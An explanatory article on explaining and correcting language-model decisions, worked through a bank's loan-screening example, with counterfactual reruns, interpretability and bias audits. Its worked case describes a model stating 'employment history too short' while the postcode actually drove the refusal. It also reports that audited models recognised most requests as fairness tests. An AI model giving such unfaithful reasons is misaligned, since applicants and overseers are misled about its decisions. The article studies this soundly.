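# Explaining and correcting the decisions of AI models

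## Background: models, decisions and kinds of explanation

Explaining an AI model's decision means finding out what led the model to that output rather than another. Correcting it means changing something so that the model decides better next time. Anyone who starts from the wrong explanation is likely to change the wrong thing. Programmers can mostly explain the decisions of conventional software by reading its code. If a program refuses a loan, for example, the code contains a rule for refusing it. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain no such written rule. They produce text, and people increasingly use that text to make decisions.

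Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. One applicant has an income of 31,000, has spent 14 months in their present job, has one late payment on record and lives at a given postcode. The model refuses the loan and gives the reason as "employment history too short". The applicant and the bank's credit manager both want to know whether that is the real reason. If the refusal was a mistake, the manager also has to make sure the model doesn't repeat it with the next similar applicant.

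### From an application to a decision

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and large models have billions of weights, which nobody sets by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train the network on an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. A language model's task during pre-training is to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on smaller, selected data, for example to make it an assistant that follows instructions.

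When the loan application arrives, software splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Each token is converted into a list of numbers, which each layer of the network updates in turn. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. They differ from one application to the next, even though the model's weights stay the same.

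Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer adds something to the running list and passes it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write this, slightly simplified, as

h(new) = h(old) + attention + MLP

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, so the activations at the word "refuse" can depend on the income stated several lines earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step uses a small network inside the layer to transform the activations at each position separately.

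After the last layer the model has a score for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z/T) ÷ the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Suppose "refuse" scores 2 and "approve" scores 1 for a borderline application, and ignore all other tokens. At temperature 1, the model refuses with a probability of 73%, so it would approve more than a quarter of identical applications. At temperature 0.5, the probability of refusal rises to 88%. At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the highest score.

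Even with the temperature turned down, the same input often does not give the same answer. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which it adds. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of the two best scores is higher when the two are nearly tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). Some users cannot turn the temperature down at all. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores that setting, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many developers' models. Anyone who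 wants to learn something from a model's answers therefore has to ask the same question several times to avoid mistaking chance variation for a real effect.

After drawing a token, the software adds it to the text and runs the model again to produce the next one. The model generates both the decision, "refuse", and the stated reason, "employment history too short", in this way. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the reason describes the computation that led to the refusal. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Those steps are also generated text, although the answer can draw on them.

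The bank puts a system prompt before the application. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Here it might contain the bank's lending policy and a request to answer "approve" or "refuse" with the main reason. The model receives the instructions, the application and any other documents as one text, which must fit into the context window, the amount of text that the model can take into account at once.

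A frozen model is one whose weights nobody changes after deployment. Even if an applicant complains and the credit manager agrees, the same weights will process the next application. The model's behaviour can still vary, because of sampling and because the bank can change the text it sends. A provider's customers also can't always be sure that the weights are frozen. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), providers may put a new version behind an old model name without saying so. Some providers offer dated versions, which help until they are withdrawn. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is withdrawing, gives a shutdown date of December 11, 2026 for the version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025.

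### Where an explanation can come from

Someone who doubts the refusal can change 14 months to 60 in the application, leave everything else as it was, and run the model again to see whether the answer changes. This counterfactual query needs only ordinary access to the model, and it directly tests influence, meaning whether a factor changed the decision. Barez and colleagues call the study of models through pairs of inputs and outputs behavioural interpretability, and note that it treats the model as a black box. The credit manager may learn that a factor matters without learning how the model gets from that factor to the answer.

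Asking the model is easier still. The result is a self-explanation, the model's own account in words of why it gave an answer. It shows which factors the model mentions, but these may not be the factors that influenced the answer. Whether the explanation could have influenced the answer depends on when the model writes it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that predict and then explain from systems that explain and then predict. In a system that predicts first, the decision depends only on the application, and the explanation depends on both the application and the decision, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce the decision. An explanation written first can help to produce the decision, though the model may also largely ignore it.

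One reason to ask a model to explain its decisions, even though the answer is only more text, is that the model might have information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. This is called privileged access. Barez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis, and it is best to leave it as one for now.

The remaining source is the activations. Researchers can test whether the numbers at a certain layer carry information about, say, the applicant's postcode. The model may not use that information, so researchers also alter those numbers while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability. It can reveal things that no experiment on the input can, but it takes expertise and computing time, and its results are often incomplete. It also requires access to the inside of the model, which a bank that rents a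 model over the internet usually doesn't have.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output.

"Employment history too short" is certainly plausible. Lenders care about steady work, 14 months is not long, and a loan officer would read the phrase without surprise. None of this bears on whether it is faithful. Suppose, purely to fix the terms, that everything hung on punctuation: the model refuses when the income reads "31,000", approves when it reads "31000", and gives the same answer whatever the length of employment. The stated reason would then be plausible and unfaithful. "Refused because of the comma in the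 income" would be faithful, and hardly anyone would believe it. (What the loan model really responded to is a matter for experiments on its input; the comma is only a supposition.)

Explanations are most dangerous when they are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An absurd explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious. They argue that human approval cannot establish faithfulness, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

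They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simple enough to be useful leaves out part of the computation, so no useful explanation would meet a strict standard. The practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. This seems right, but there is no standard account of what a model's "reasoning process" is, so every measure of faithfulness relies on a stand-in for it.

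Faithfulness is easy to confuse with two other qualities. One is usefulness, which Sun lists separately as utility and which means that the explanation helps its reader do something, such as decide when to rely on the model. The other is the quality of the decision itself. If a model refused people because of their postcode and its explanation gave that reason, the explanation would be faithful, but the decision might well be unfair and still need correcting.

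### Correcting a model without retraining it

More training is the obvious way to correct a model's bad decisions, but most users cannot do it. Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through Claude's standard programming interface, though it invites interested customers to enquire. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Organisations that run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for download, can still retrain it if they have the hardware and staff.

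To correct a loan decision, a bank could fine-tune its existing model rather than develop a new one. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but some kinds of fine-tuning are cheap. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Somebody still has to collect examples, run the training and check the result, which is a lot of work for one complaint.

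Fine-tuning a model to correct one kind of decision also risks damaging the other things it does. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of adapting a language model and names two dangers of full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. These are catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it acquires new ones, and unintended drift in behaviour. A loan model trained to give less weight to short employment might also give less weight to late payments, or become worse at reading payslips.

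Changing a model's weights after deployment also makes earlier safety evaluations out of date, as Barez and colleagues observe, because they tested a previous version of the model. They discuss models that continue to learn in use, but the point holds for any retraining. The bank would have to repeat its checks for, say, discrimination or the disclosure of private data.

A correction that leaves the weights alone still changes the model's behaviour and still needs checking. Its advantage is that the bank can undo it. If a new instruction works badly, the credit manager can delete it. Ostermann and colleagues describe fine-tuning as hard to reverse, although the bank can reverse it if somebody has kept a copy of the old weights.

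There are three places to put such a correction:

- **Instructions.** The bank adds a line to the system prompt, for example that 12 months in a job is enough. The line then accompanies every application. It costs almost nothing, but models can be sensitive to its exact wording.
- **External memory.** This is a store of notes outside the model. The credit manager's comment on the refusal becomes a note, and when a similar application arrives, software finds the note and places it before the model. The correction works only if the search brings up the right note at the right time.
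- **Activations.** Changing a model's behaviour by adding to or altering its activations while it runs is called steering. In a common version, researchers record the activations for two contrasting texts, take the difference as a direction v, and add a multiple of it at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength. Steering requires access to the inside of the model.

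A correction has to do more than reverse one refusal, wherever the bank makes it. It has generality if it also fixes related cases, such as an applicant with 13 months in the job and a similar record. It has locality if it leaves unrelated cases alone, so the model still refuses an applicant with a long employment history but no means of repaying the loan. An instruction to approve everybody would have generality but not locality, because it would also approve the applicant who can't repay.

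## How a person's reasons differ from the results of querying a model

Before the bank had a model, a loan officer would have turned the applicant down, and the applicant could have asked why. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of what philosophers and social scientists know about explanation, cites an argument that people who credit a machine with human traits will expect its explanations to take the same form as explanations of human behaviour. That makes it useful to know how people explain their decisions and how often they get their own reasons wrong.

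### What people do when they explain

Miller drew on a survey of more than 250 publications. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and his first finding is that such questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened wants to know why P happened rather than Q, and Miller calls Q the foil. His example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If a user asks why it chose "spider" rather than "beetle", a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user then asks why it did not choose "octopus", the number of legs does not explain the choice, because an octopus also has eight. The right answer is that the program only classifies arthropods.

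The loan applicant's question changes with the foil in the same way. The answer to "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" might be "14 months in the job". That cannot be the answer to "Why did you refuse me when you approved my colleague, who started the same week?", but the late payment might be. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that the contrast makes explaining easier, because the explainer only needs to know how the two cases differ, not everything that led to either. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) mentions David-Hillel Ruben's view that contrast needs no theory of its own because traditional theories of explanation can accommodate it.

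People also explain selectively. The refusal depended on the income, the size of the loan, the bank's policy and a long chain of earlier causes. Nobody wants the full list, so the explainer picks one or two causes, and Miller notes that cognitive biases influence the choice. Statistics make poor explanations by themselves. A listener told that "most people with short employment records fall behind" still wants to know why. Finally, explainers fit the answer to what they think the listener already knows. An officer might tell the applicant "you haven't been in your job long enough" and tell a colleague "fails on tenure, and the late payment didn't help". Both answers can be honest, but the freedom to select causes also makes it easy to omit an embarrassing one.

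Most accounts of causation in Miller's review use a counterfactual test, by which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. People seem to apply this test by imagining what would have happened without C. In an experiment Miller describes, Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they judged whether a collision with another ball had caused a ball to go through a gate. Their eyes followed the path the ball would have taken without the collision. The simple test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If the short employment and the late payment would each have led to a refusal, removing only one would not change the decision, yet it would be odd to say that neither mattered.

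### Explaining and justifying

"Why" has another ambiguity, which Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: it can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Physics explains how come planets are round, which nobody intended, whereas ball bearings are round for a purpose, because their designers wanted them to roll. A loan officer's reason usually answers "what for?", and listeners judge whether it is a good reason as well as whether it is true.

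In *Explanation and justification*, the legal scholar Hadfield bases her argument on the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. She defines an explanation as identifying what caused the decision, and a justification as showing that it was acceptable under the rules and norms of the community. She imagines scanning a loan officer's brain during the decision and learning that a certain region was instrumental in the refusal. This causal claim would be true but useless to the applicant, because it is neither a good nor a bad reason for refusing. "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a valid justification, but the applicant's race, their neighbourhood or the output of a random number generator is not.

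Two of these examples apply directly to the loan model. The application contains a postcode, so the bank can justify the refusal only if the postcode didn't cause it. Hadfield allows for this, saying that people need causal detail to the extent that a rule forbids certain causes. The random number generator is more awkward. Software samples the model's answers, so when the model refuses a borderline applicant whom it would have approved on the next draw, the refusal is partly due to chance.

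Some philosophers would give justification priority. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, define an algorithm's justifiability as its ability to help people understand why its decision is correct, and argue that justifiability serves fairness and trust better than transparency about the algorithm's workings. Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification*, hold that the form an explanation should take depends on who is justifying what to whom. *Explanation and the right to explanation* argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

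These arguments are persuasive about what the applicant is owed, but they are less useful to the credit manager, who has to repair the model. A competent writer can give a sound justification for a decision that somebody made for other reasons. If the model writes a good case for refusing, the bank learns that the refusal is defensible, but not what to change if it was a mistake.

### How well people know their own reasons

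It would be unfair to hold a model's self-explanations to a standard that people do not meet. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the best-known evidence on people, describes a study in which interviewers posing as market researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality, and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

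In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The eight pairs that the experimenters had planted raised the average frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, about a third agreed that the words had probably had an effect. But the number of students who reported an influence bore little relation to the estimated number who had been influenced. Depending on the target word, it ranged from 0% to 244% of that estimate.

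People also name causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

That last result fits Nisbett and Wilson's proposal that when people say why they did something, they infer a plausible cause, as an outsider would, rather than consult a record of their own thinking. They are right when the real cause happens to be conspicuous and plausible. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, people give plausible explanations, some of which are faithful.

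The stocking study can only show an effect across a group, since no one can tell which individuals would have chosen another pair in another position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a test that works for individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had *not* chosen, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Counting every kind of detection, including what people said in interviews afterwards, the figure was at most 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference to how often people noticed.

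Three raters who did not know which choices had been swapped scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. Some people cited features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so the real preference sometimes persisted. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

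### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

Psychologists have disputed the 1977 paper ever since. The neatest reply, about the stockings, is an argument Smith and Miller made in 1978, which Newell and Shanks take up in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). Shoppers looked at the pairs one after another, usually from left to right. Suppose each shopper followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer it". With identical stockings, the rule always selects the last pair, which is usually the one on the right. The shopper compared quality throughout, so "quality" is a correct report, and position only set the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks say that, by the same logic, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's is not unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics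 confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself.

A commentary published with the article by Newell and Shanks adds that the study invited people to make something up. If four pairs are identical, there is no good reason for preferring one, and any reason a shopper offers will be wrong. Testing introspection this way is like testing colour vision in the dark. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects to the handling of the evidence, arguing that the review of earlier research was selective and that cues about what the experimenters expected could account for the new data. Nisbett and Wilson themselves had told readers that they picked situations in which they thought people would be wrong. (They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.)

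The most direct test is also much larger. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. Some participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, each with nine attributes such as size and traffic, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the person did, which suggests that people know something about their choices that an outsider cannot infer.

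This seems to refute the strong claim that people only guess about themselves. However, the conditions were favourable, because the attributes were listed for participants and about half of those in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute. The correlations stayed high when those participants were excluded. Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured, including how much insight people thought they had, predicted who would be accurate. A listener cannot tell whether a sincere and detailed reason is right from the reason alone.

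### Running the decision again

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, start from the unreliability of people's accounts of their own decisions. Discrimination law often has to establish how and why an employer or lender made a choice, but the people who made it may lie or may not know. If an algorithm made the choice, an investigator can ask how the decision would have differed if one feature of the applicant had been different. There is no useful way to ask a person the same question. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that the investigator can't find the answer by reading the code, only by running the algorithm.

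They distinguish the screener, which scores applicants, from the trainer, the procedure that builds the screener from data. Besides rerunning the screener, an investigator should be able to see which data the trainer used and which outcome its designers chose for it to predict, since prejudice can enter through either choice. They therefore argue that the law must require organisations to store all the components, including the training data, and to open them to examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is today.

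A bank that rents a language model meets only some of these conditions. It can change an application and run the model again if it has kept its applications and prompts and the provider still offers the same version. It usually cannot see the training data. Knowing the training objective doesn't help either, because the model was pre-trained to predict the next piece of text, not who repays a loan. The bank can learn what changes the decision, but it is unlikely to learn how the model came to respond that way.

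The rerun is a good test of whether changing one input changes a decision, but that may be a narrower test than people think. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* that estimating the effect of race on decisions misses bias in decisions that are formally race-blind. They would look instead for unjustified disparities, such as when a rule favours one group over similarly qualified members of another. A loan model that isn't given race could fail such a test while passing every rerun on race. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* discusses a hypothetical risk predictor in a place where police enter predominantly black schools and never white ones, so race shapes the records before the predictor uses them. Changing only the entry for race would not undo that.

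A bank can also query a loan officer, by showing the officer a hundred invented applications and estimating how much weight the officer gives each fact, much as Morris and colleagues did. The estimates describe the officer's general habits, but they don't show what would have happened to this applicant on the day if one fact had been different. The bank can't reliably test that by changing the fact and resubmitting the application, because the officer would remember the first version and that could influence the second decision.

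### A program that recited its rules

In the 1970s, asking a program for its reasons was nearly the same as examining how it worked. MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, recommended treatments for hospital patients with bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that people had written, such as rules linking an organism's appearance and growth to its probable identity. When a doctor typed "why", the program displayed the rule it was applying. Hadfield recounts that the developers included this feature because they thought doctors would not follow a computer whose reasons they could not understand.

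A loan program of this type might contain the rule "refuse if the applicant has been in the job for less than 18 months". It would explain a refusal by copying the rule it had just used. If an applicant with 14 months in the job were refused, rerunning the program with 60 months would stop the rule from applying, as the explanation implies. The explanation and the rerun could disagree only if the program had a bug.

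Reciting the rule still did not justify it. The applicant would learn that the threshold was 18 months, but not why the bank thought that was sensible. With MYCIN, doctors had to judge whether a rule was sensible, and they could reject the program's advice if they found a crucial step unjustified.

### Asking and querying a language model

A language model has no such rule to copy because, as Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The credit manager can ask the model why it refused an applicant, as one would ask the officer, and can also query it, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. Asking produces text from a model trained on many human accounts of why lenders refuse people, while querying produces further decisions, and the two may disagree. If the model still refuses the applicant when the employment history is changed to 60 months, the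 manager should doubt the explanation "employment history too short", however reasonable it sounds. Even then, the short employment history may have been one of two causes, each enough for a refusal.

Queries test only the foils that somebody thought of, and they don't give the manager a reason in Hadfield's sense. An officer who says "14 months is too short" commits to applying that standard to later decisions. The applicant can come back after two years and expect a different answer, and a colleague can object that the officer approved somebody with 12 months last week. Even a mistaken reason can affect later decisions, because the officer may try to follow it. The loan model's sentence doesn't affect its next decision unless the bank adds it to the text that the model receives, and only the bank can commit to the standard it states.

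| Kind of answer | Who commits to what | Can anyone check it? | What it implies for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loan officer's reason | The officer, to treating similar applicants alike | Partly, against the officer's other decisions | The same treatment, if the officer keeps to it |
| A rule that an expert system recites | The people who wrote the rule, to its content | Yes, by reading the rule and running the program | The same rule applies until someone rewrites it |
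| A language model's self-explanation | Nobody, unless the bank adopts the reason | Partly, by querying the model | Nothing on its own |
| Queries to a frozen model | Nobody, since the result is a measurement | Yes, by repeating the runs | Probably the same response to a very similar application |
| The bank's justification | The bank, to the decision being acceptable | Yes, against its rules, with queries where a rule forbids a cause | The bank must be able to defend a similar decision on the same grounds |

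## Finding what drove a decision by changing the input

The credit manager can test the stated reason, "employment history too short", with counterfactual queries, by giving the model altered copies of the application and comparing its answers. Those answers vary by chance, so a single rerun proves little and the manager has to run a small experiment.

### Setting up

The first step is to vary only the application and keep everything else fixed, including the model version, the system prompt and the temperature. The settings should be the ones the bank uses for real applicants, since the refusal rate depends on them. Some variation will remain. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that a model's accuracy can differ by a few points between repeated runs at nominally fixed settings. Reasoning models vary most, because an early difference can grow over a long chain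 of thought.

Using a dated model version is the best available way to keep the model fixed between runs, but it doesn't guarantee an identical system. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one prompt to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each, between March and May 2026. They recorded the code that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration behind each answer. Even the most stable dated version returned 37 different codes. A new code can reflect different hardware or software rather than different weights, so this doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed. But the manager can't tell from the name alone whether two runs used the same system.

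Next, the manager reruns the original application, perhaps 100 times. This shows how consistently the model refuses it and gives a baseline for the other versions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that small computing differences between runs matter when a token's probability is between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Borderline applications therefore need the most reruns.

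### Choosing the changes

Changing one fact at a time is the natural way to start, because a clear difference in the answers then has only one likely cause. But some facts have to change together. If the file includes a payslip with a start date 14 months ago, changing "14 months" to "60 months" without also changing the start date creates a contradiction, and the model may respond to that instead.

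Deciding what else to change is harder when a fact has shaped the rest of someone's life. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Uncovering Algorithmic Discrimination*, imagine that a university denies Clara tenure because she has published only 12 papers. Mike, who also has 12, doesn't get tenure either, which suggests that Clara's gender made no difference. But if Clara published fewer papers because she became a mother, the right comparison may be Vincent, who has 18 and got tenure. In the loan case, changing only the postcode shows whether the model responds to it. Changing the income and rent as well, to match the new area, is a way to estimate how the applicant might have fared after living somewhere else. The manager needs the first comparison to repair the model, while someone judging whether the bank treats people fairly may need the second.

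The altered file can be invented or come from a real application that differs in the right way. An invented file keeps everything else identical, but it may describe somebody who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with ten years in the same job. The model's response to that file may be poor evidence of how it treats real ones. A real application describes a possible person, but it usually differs from the original in several details, any of which might explain a different answer. A reasonable compromise is to edit the original file using values from real ones.

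Deleting a fact can also affect the decision in its own way, since a model may treat a missing postcode as a sign of an incomplete application. Replacing the postcode avoids this, but the result then depends on the replacement, so the manager should try several before concluding anything about postcodes in general. The manager can also test an edit that ought not to matter, such as a new reference number. If that changes the refusal rate too, the other differences are weaker evidence of what drove the decision.

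Each run should start a fresh conversation, so the model never sees two versions together. The manager should also shuffle the versions rather than run all the originals on Monday and all the altered files on Tuesday. Otherwise, a change in the provider's system on Monday night would look like an effect of the edit.

### The loan application, rerun

The manager runs three versions 100 times each: the original, one with five years in the job, and one with another postcode.

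| Version | Refusals in 100 runs | Fall from the original | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88 | | |
| Five years in the job | 84 | 4 points | about −6 to 14 |
| Another postcode | 31 | 57 points | about 46 to 68 |

The interval gives the range of true differences that fit the counts reasonably well. For refusal rates p₁ and p₂, each measured over n runs, the usual approximation is

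(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

For job length, the square root is √[(0.88 × 0.12 + 0.84 × 0.16) ÷ 100], or 0.049. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.6 points either side of the 4-point difference. For the postcode, the same calculation gives a margin of 11.1 points either side of the 57-point difference.

The interval for job length includes zero, so the counts are consistent with no effect, but also with an effect of up to 14 points. If the difference stayed at 4 points, it would take about 580 runs of each version for the interval to exclude zero. The uncertainty hardly matters to the manager, because the model would still refuse the applicant 84 times in 100 after five years in the job, compared with 31 times in 100 with another postcode. The refusal was driven by the postcode rather than by job length, which was the reason the model gave.

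All 100 runs used the same application, so they explain only this refusal. The manager would have to repeat the experiment on other files to learn how widely the postcode matters. Testing many facts also risks false positives. Out of twenty facts that have no effect, about one will produce a 95% interval that excludes zero by chance. Choosing the changes in advance and requiring stronger evidence when there are many reduces this risk.

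Job length might still matter in combination with something else. If the effects of job length and postcode simply add up, the model should refuse a file with both changes 88 − 4 − 57 = 27 times. Suppose it refused only 7 times. Longer employment would then cut refusals by 24 points under the new postcode, from 31 to 7, but by only 4 points under the old one, which is an interaction. The comparison with 27 has a margin of about 15 points, because it combines the errors of four counts, so a result of 20 would not establish an interaction.

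Changing facts in combination can also reveal two causes that were each enough for a refusal, which changing one fact at a time would miss. But the number of versions doubles with every fact. Testing all combinations of four facts takes 16 files, or 1,600 calls to the model at 100 runs each, and ten facts would take 102,400 calls.

### Stand-ins and silent updates

Changing a fact in the input does not change other details that point to the original. *Beyond the Name* (2026) studied résumés with identifying details removed and found that an applicant's ethnocultural background could still be inferred. The paper notes that this alone does not show any effect on hiring. In the loan file, an employer's address might reveal roughly where the applicant lives, so even if the new postcode had made no difference, the manager could not have concluded that location was irrelevant.

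A single fact can also suggest several things. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that names rarely indicate only one attribute. Similarly, a postcode may suggest house prices, typical incomes or the ethnic make-up of an area. The 57 points show that the postcode mattered, but not which of these associations was responsible. To find out more, the manager could try postcodes that are similar in income but differ in ethnic make-up, then postcodes that are similar in ethnic make-up but differ in income.

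Over a longer investigation, the provider may well update the model without announcing it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts for which a model gave two first tokens almost equal probability, so that even a tiny change in the model would make one of them clearly more likely. They monitored 53 commercial services with such prompts for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for one model to a different one. The manager can check for this by rerunning the original at the end of the experiment. If the refusal rate is no longer near 88%, something other than the input has changed.

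### Audits that changed neighbourhoods and names

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the postcode experiment on a large scale in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took real American mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and made a second version of each, replacing the neighbourhood's figures with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's finances stayed the same. They gave the resulting 8,373 pairs to four small open-weight models.

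Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate. But when it refused both versions of a New York application, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of their counterparts, a difference that an audit of decisions alone would have missed. The prompts stated each neighbourhood's minority percentage and contained no credit score, which may have led the models to rely on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full application.

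Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less when they changed only applicants' names. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five larger and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or gender remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When the models ranked four applicants, being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 of a place, about as large an effect as any demographic one.

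Their study also shows how easily an audit can mislead. When given four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the requests were for, they described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias. Such a side-by-side comparison doesn't show how a model treats applicants it sees one at a time. In another part of the study, a reworded instruction seemed to disadvantage Black applicants. But the schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. The apparent effect disappeared when Vohra and Ravikiran compared equivalent applications.

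The two audits do not contradict each other, since they used different models and a name is a different cue from a stated neighbourhood. Finding that names have no effect would not show the bank that postcodes have no effect on its own model's decisions.

### The smallest change that would alter the decision

So far the manager has chosen a change and measured its effect. The manager can also start from the decision and search for the smallest change that would reverse it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations, partly with European data-protection law in mind. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this information without understanding the model.

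"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" defines the ideal explanation as the "closest possible world" in which the outcome is different. If x is the original application and f the model's decision, the task is to find the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) for which f(x′) is "approve". With a language model, "approve" has to mean something like approval in more than half of the runs.

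The number of model calls needed depends on the search method. Suppose the model usually refuses at an income of 31,000 and usually approves at 63,000, with refusals falling steadily in between. To find the threshold where approvals overtake refusals, the manager can test the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeat. At 100 runs per round, five rounds take 500 calls and narrow the threshold to a range of 1,000. Searching over several facts at once takes more calls.

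Somebody also has to decide which changes count as small. There is no standard way to compare 1,000 of income with six months in a job, and Wachter and colleagues do not prescribe one. Several small changes, such as a somewhat higher income, a clean payment record or another postcode, might each reverse the decision, and each would give a true counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several explanations, which is sensible because otherwise the bank could mention the income and leave out the postcode without saying anything false. If nearly any small change reverses a decision, the main finding is that the case was borderline, and it would be a mistake to single out one fact as the cause.

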